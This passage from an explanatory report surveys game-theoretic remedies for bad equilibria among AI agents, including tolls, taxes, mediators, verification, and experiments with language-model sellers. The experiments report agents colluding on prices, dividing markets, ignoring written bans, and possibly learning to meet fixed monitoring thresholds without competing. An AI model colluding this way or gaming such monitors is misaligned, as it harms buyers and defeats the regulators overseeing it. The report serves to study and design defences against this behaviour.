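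Checks on language-model agents are at an earlier stage. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies model checking to a single language model that makes decisions in small tasks without remembering earlier steps. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains how to represent an agent's memory and tool use as states, so that a model checker can search for runs in which, for example, the agent exceeds its budget. Neither method checks whether the agent's behaviour is an equilibrium.

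*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no earlier work that uses formal verification of multi-agent systems to check whether language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. Its system checks individual messages during a negotiation, which is fast enough for live use but does not verify every course the negotiation could take.

Size is one obstacle to going further. Even when sellers remember only the last period, the standard pricing market has 225 states and 225 possible steps from each, or 50,625 steps in total. That is nearly eight times as many as in EVE's largest test with the servers. A language model that reads 100 periods of prices has far more states.

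Checking the equilibria also requires a precise statement of each agent's goal, but a firm may instruct its agent in a few sentences of English. Fish and colleagues found that small changes in the wording of such instructions had large effects on prices. Even when the goals are precise, the check doesn't cover agents that fail to choose best responses or learning agents whose behavior never settles.

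Rational verification doesn't require a model of how each agent behaves. Brice and colleagues point out that it may be easier to identify the aims of a complex robot or a person than to model their behaviour. The method is better suited to checking the rules of a small protocol, such as one for sharing a channel, than to certifying a market full of language models. If the check finds a bad equilibrium, the designer can change the rules before any agents use them.

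## Which changes to incentives or market rules remove the bad equilibrium?

A designer can respond to a bad equilibrium by changing what the agents' actions cost, without changing the agents. The oldest method is a toll, which makes each agent pay for the externality it would otherwise ignore.

### Tolls

On Pigou's two roads, all 1,000 drivers crowd onto the narrow road and travel for 1,000 minutes in total, although 750 would be enough. Suppose the operator charges each driver on the narrow road a toll worth half a minute. With *x* drivers there, the trip and toll together are equivalent to *x*/1000 + 1/2 minutes, compared with 1 minute on the wide road. The two are equal at *x* = 500, so the drivers split evenly (give or take one), and total travel time falls to 750 minutes.

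The right toll equals the total delay that one more driver causes the others at the best split. With 500 drivers on the narrow road, an extra driver slows 500 people by a thousandth of a minute each, so the toll is half a minute. On the road that clogs suddenly, where a trip takes (*x*/1000)¹⁰ minutes, the same rule gives a toll of about 0.91 minutes.

Pigou's drivers gain nothing from the toll unless they get the money back. A driver on the wide road still spends a minute, and one on the narrow road spends half a minute and pays a toll worth another half. The operator collects tolls worth the 250 minutes saved. In Braess's network, a toll can help without anyone paying it. The new route takes 70 minutes when it is empty, so a toll worth 13 minutes on the new road makes that route no better than the old ones, which take 83. Nobody then uses the new road, and every trip takes 83 minutes instead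 of 92.

To set the toll, the operator must know how travel time rises with traffic and how much drivers would pay to save time. Suppose it believes that a minute is worth 20 cents to them and charges 10 cents. If a minute is really worth 40 cents, the toll deters drivers only as much as a quarter-minute delay would, so 750 drivers take the narrow road and the total is 812.5 minutes. A toll half the right size still removes three quarters of the loss. An operator that can count traffic can charge each driver for the delay they cause at the current level of traffic, *x*/1000 minutes, and the drivers again split evenly, without the operator having to work out the best split in advance.

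The same approach works in the job queue. Flooding the queue raises the payoff to an agent's firm by 1 whatever the other agent does, so charging more than 1 for flooding makes holding back the better choice.

### Rewards within a budget

Removing a bad equilibrium is harder when agents interact over many rounds and the designer wants the system to meet a specification. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem equilibrium design. Each agent receives a payoff in every state the system visits and maximises its long-run average payoff. The designer can add rewards for particular agents in particular states, up to a fixed budget.

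In the weak version of the problem, the designer looks for rewards under which at least one equilibrium meets the specification. The strong version also requires every other equilibrium to meet it.

In one of their examples, two delivery robots share a grid three squares wide and two high. Each robot travels back and forth between its own pair of opposite corners, passing through one of the two middle squares. A robot loses 1 per move and earns 3 per delivery, so if it delivers every second move, it averages 1/2 per move. In some equilibria the robots use different middle squares, and in others they keep meeting in the same one and may collide. The designer can give one robot an extra 1 for each delivery through the lower middle square, and the other an extra 1 for each delivery through the upper one. Each robot then averages 1 per move on its rewarded route and less on any other, so the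 robots take separate routes in every equilibrium.

The budget in this model counts each reward once, even if an agent collects it many times. The robots collect their rewards on every trip, so a real operator would have to pay them each time.

If the specification is in general temporal logic, both the weak and strong versions are PSPACE-complete. Finding suitable rewards is then no harder, in terms of complexity class, than checking a system whose rewards are already fixed. With a GR(1) specification, the weak version is NP-complete, so a computer can quickly verify a proposed solution. The strong version is harder because verifying a solution includes ruling out every bad equilibrium.

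Even a small budget allows many reward schemes. The standard pricing market has 225 states and two sellers, so there are 450 places to put a reward and about 159 billion ways to distribute up to five units among them. Gutierrez and colleagues also assume that the designer knows the whole game, including every agent's payoffs.

### A charge for failed requests

Taxes can replace rewards as incentives. In *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games*, Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2023) study agents whose first priority is to meet a goal and whose second is to keep their average costs low. A tax cannot make such an agent give up a goal it could reach, but it can influence which strategy the agent chooses among those that do equally well on the goal.

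A charge of one cent for each failed request is enough to remove the bad equilibrium in the shared channel, where both agents request the channel in every round and neither gets through. With the charge, each agent loses a cent a round. An agent that stopped requesting would still not get through, but it would pay nothing, so it prefers to stop.

This charge leaves another bad equilibrium, in which both agents wait forever because each would block the channel if the other made a request. A second charge, of one cent to each agent whenever both wait, removes it. Against any fixed strategy without random choices, an agent can now avoid all charges by doing the opposite of its rival in each round. If neither agent got through infinitely often, from some round on they would always both request or both wait, and each would pay every time. Either could do better by doing the opposite of the other.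 Every equilibrium without random choices therefore meets the designer's requirement that at least one agent gets through infinitely often. Agents that take turns never pay.

The resulting equilibrium can meet the requirement and still be unfair, as when one agent requests the channel in every round and the other gives up. Hyland and colleagues show that taxes based on what has happened so far can achieve more than fixed ones. But no tax will make an agent give way if it puts its goal above any cost, as the agents with incompatible orders to rewrite one program might.

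### Competing in the choice of agent

Principals also affect one another when they choose which agents to use. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat this choice as a game in which each strategy combines a model, a prompt and tools. In their example, agents for two firms bargain over a contract. Each firm picks a strong or a cheap model, and the second firm can add a tool that provides market prices. The first number in each cell is the first firm's payoff.

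| | First: strong | First: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Second: strong** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Second: cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Second: strong, with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Second: cheap, with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first firm does better with the cheap model, and the second does best with the cheap model and the tool, whatever the other does. With these choices each gets 3.90, although both would get more if they used strong models without the tool. The tool costs 0.91 and adds only 0.24 to the value of the deal, but it gives the second firm a larger share.

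Madmon and Tennenholtz propose changing this game through a mediator, such as the platform where the agents meet. If the mediator bans the tool, both firms choose the cheap model and their total payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest in the table. The second firm's payoff falls slightly, from 3.90 to 3.85, so it would oppose the ban unless the first firm shared some of its 0.72 gain.

A mediator can also promise payments that it never has to make. Suppose two firms each choose free text or a structured format for their agents' negotiations. If both choose free text, the first firm gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the structured format, the payoffs are reversed, and if their choices differ, each gets –2. The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to any firm that chooses free text when the other does not. Free text is then better for each firm whatever the other does, so both choose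 it and the mediator pays nothing. For a fairer result, the mediator could instead toss a coin to pick a format and recommend it to both firms. Each would get 4 on average, and neither would gain by ignoring the recommendation if the other followed it.

The 2026 revision, *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, adds a case study based on records of bargaining between language models. Two principals, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models, and their payoffs are the models' average results across dozens of bargaining settings. In the only equilibrium without a mediator, Alice chooses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob chooses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a total payoff of about 0.073.

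Restricting both to Gemini models raised the total by 11%, but only when the platform also excluded the old Gemini 1.5 Flash. With that model available, a second equilibrium existed that was worse than the outcome with no restriction. A platform that restricted the choice without knowing the payoffs could therefore have done harm.

Recommendations with vouchers did better. The platform picks a pair of models at random from a chosen distribution, recommends one to each principal, and pays vouchers if both follow the recommendations. This raised the total by about 30%, or 20% after subtracting the cost of the vouchers. These figures are calculations from average payoffs, and Madmon and Tennenholtz did not test whether real firms would follow the recommendations.

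### A warning, damages and a new seller

Garra tested three remedies for high prices in the standard pricing market, using pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers. Garra ran each remedy seven times with each of Fish and colleagues' two prompts, for 300 periods per run. Only the second prompt mentions that undercutting increases sales.

The first remedy was a warning in the prompt that a regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise sustained high prices. The second was a deduction from profits, modelled on the damages a cartel can expect to pay. The third was an extra seller that charged a random price between 1.43 and 1.52. The table shows average prices over the last 50 periods, with the number of runs above the competitive price in brackets.

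| Remedy | Competitive price | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.473 | 1.730 (7 of 7) | 1.398 (2 of 7) |
| Warning | 1.473 | 1.582 (6 of 7) | 1.453 (4 of 7) |
| Expected damages | 1.473 | 1.508 (3 of 7) | 1.432 (2 of 7) |
| Extra seller | 1.389 | 1.325 (0 of 7) | 1.290 (0 of 7) |

The warning removed more than half of the overcharge with the first prompt. With the second prompt, prices were higher with the warning than without it, but seven runs are too few to show that the warning raised them.

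The regulator keeps a running total of damages for each seller. Each period, it retains 90% of the old total and adds 15% of that period's overcharge. The overcharge is the seller's price minus 1.473, multiplied by its sales. The regulator multiplies the total by a detection probability and subtracts the result from the seller's profit. The detection probability is zero for the first 24 periods. After that it is at least 2%, and it rises if prices have been high for some time or have just gone up. The sellers saw only their reduced profits, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had worked out why.

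These damages lower prices, but some collusion remains profitable. In a market of 100 potential buyers, two sellers that both kept their price at 1.65 would each earn 28.9 a period and pay about 2 in damages, leaving 26.9, compared with 22.3 if they competed. At the monopoly price, each would keep only about 17 after damages. Sellers that coordinated better than these might therefore settle on a moderately high price and pay the damages.

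Adding a third seller had the largest effect. Part of this effect was ordinary competition, since a third seller lowers the competitive price from 1.473 to 1.389. Buyers benefit from having a close substitute, as with the competitive floors in auctions. But the two original sellers priced below even the new competitive price, so their firms earned less than they could have. Garra warns that this may be too much pressure, and that the remedy requires a real business willing to enter the market.

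Garra describes the results as exploratory because they come from a single model and few runs. The difference between the two prompts was statistically significant without a remedy but not with any of the three remedies. However, a test with seven runs per prompt can easily miss a real difference.

### A written ban and monitored sanctions

A larger experiment also found that written rules had little effect. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put two language-model firms in a market with two products, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Each firm can make one of the products more cheaply. They set out to replicate an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which firms colluded by dividing the market so that each made almost only one product.

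With that experiment's demand and costs, competing firms would each make about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for them to make and 27 of the other, and both products would sell for about 63. If they divided the market to maximise joint profit, each would make 60 units of one product and the price would be 70.

The researchers compared three conditions:

- **No rule.** The firms' prompts told them only to maximise long-run profit.
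- **Written ban.** The prompts also prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production, and mentioned possible monitoring.
- **Monitored sanctions.** A conventional program watched for signs of collusion, such as a firm specialising in one product. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally a temporary suspension. Firms could clear their record by diversifying.

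Each condition had 90 runs, spread over three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and the three pairings of different models. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing specialisation and market concentration with their levels at the competitive equilibrium.

| | No rule | Written ban | Monitored sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
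| Runs with severe collusion (score 4) | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs with mild collusion (score 1) | 11% | 11% | 48% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Sanctions lowered the average score in all six combinations of models. The written ban reduced the score for two Grok firms from 3.20 to 2.40, but two GPT-5 Mini firms scored higher with the ban, at 3.60 compared with 2.93.

The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the fines. Firms in the sanctions condition also received a notice every round with their current status and advice to diversify, while the written ban never changed. A fair comparison would include the same notices without fines.

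It is also unclear how much buyers gained. The enforcement program monitored specialisation and concentration, and the score uses the same two measures. Two firms that each made 30 units of both products would score 0, yet they would charge 70, the same price as if they had divided the market completely. Total profit fell by 16% under sanctions, which suggests that prices fell too, but fines account for an unknown part of that drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to satisfy fixed thresholds without competing.

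### When sanctions hit innocent firms

The researchers set their thresholds to avoid false alarms, but they don't report how many occurred. At least one sanction took effect in 81 of the 90 runs, and the first came around the fifth round on average, when firms may still have been experimenting. Of the 43 runs that ended with only mild collusion, at least 34 must have had a sanction. It may have changed how some of those firms behaved, but some may have done nothing wrong.

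False alarms also weaken deterrence. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues require the expected sanction (its probability times its size) to be at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. If collusion brings an extra 10 a round and the regulator detects it half the time, a sanction of 20 is enough, provided that innocent firms are never sanctioned. If innocent firms are sanctioned 10% of the time, competing lowers a firm's risk of a sanction by only 40 percentage points, so the sanction must be 25, and an innocent firm loses 2.5 a round on average. If they are sanctioned 40% of the time, the sanction must be 100, and an innocent firm loses 40 a round on average, four times the extra profit from colluding.

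A regulator with outdated information can cause such errors. Suppose the unit cost in Garra's market rises from 1 to 1.2. The competitive price rises to about 1.65, but a regulator that hasn't noticed still treats any price above 1.473 as an overcharge. Two honestly competing sellers would each lose about a tenth of their profit to damages.

Concentration can mislead in the same way. In the two-product market, sanctioned firms could not clear their record while a concentration index was above 0.65. But if one firm could make a product for 40 and its rival's cost was 60 instead of 50, honest competition would give the first firm 80% of that product's sales and put the index at 0.68, above the threshold.

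### Who could set the rules

A toll is easiest to introduce when the congested resource has an owner. The operator of a computing cluster can charge for flooding it without asking the firms to agree among themselves. A stock exchange can likewise change how it processes orders. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders for a fraction of a second and process them together in an auction, so that a lead of a few microseconds would rarely matter.

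Platforms that supply models or charge for their use can also restrict tools or offer discounts. Madmon and Tennenholtz point out that open-source and decentralised systems often have no authority that could impose payments. In an open market, only a public authority could impose damages on sellers, and it would have to estimate the competitive price, which Garra could calculate.

A mediator may also have the wrong objective. Madmon and Tennenholtz mostly measure welfare as the total payoff of the principals who choose the agents. For rival sellers, that total is highest at the monopoly price. A pricing company that used its clients' private data to steer them to that price would be doing what the plaintiffs in the casino-hotel case allege. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest including affected outsiders in the model, which here means buyers. But sellers would then lose from mediation, so few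 would join unless the law or the platform required it.
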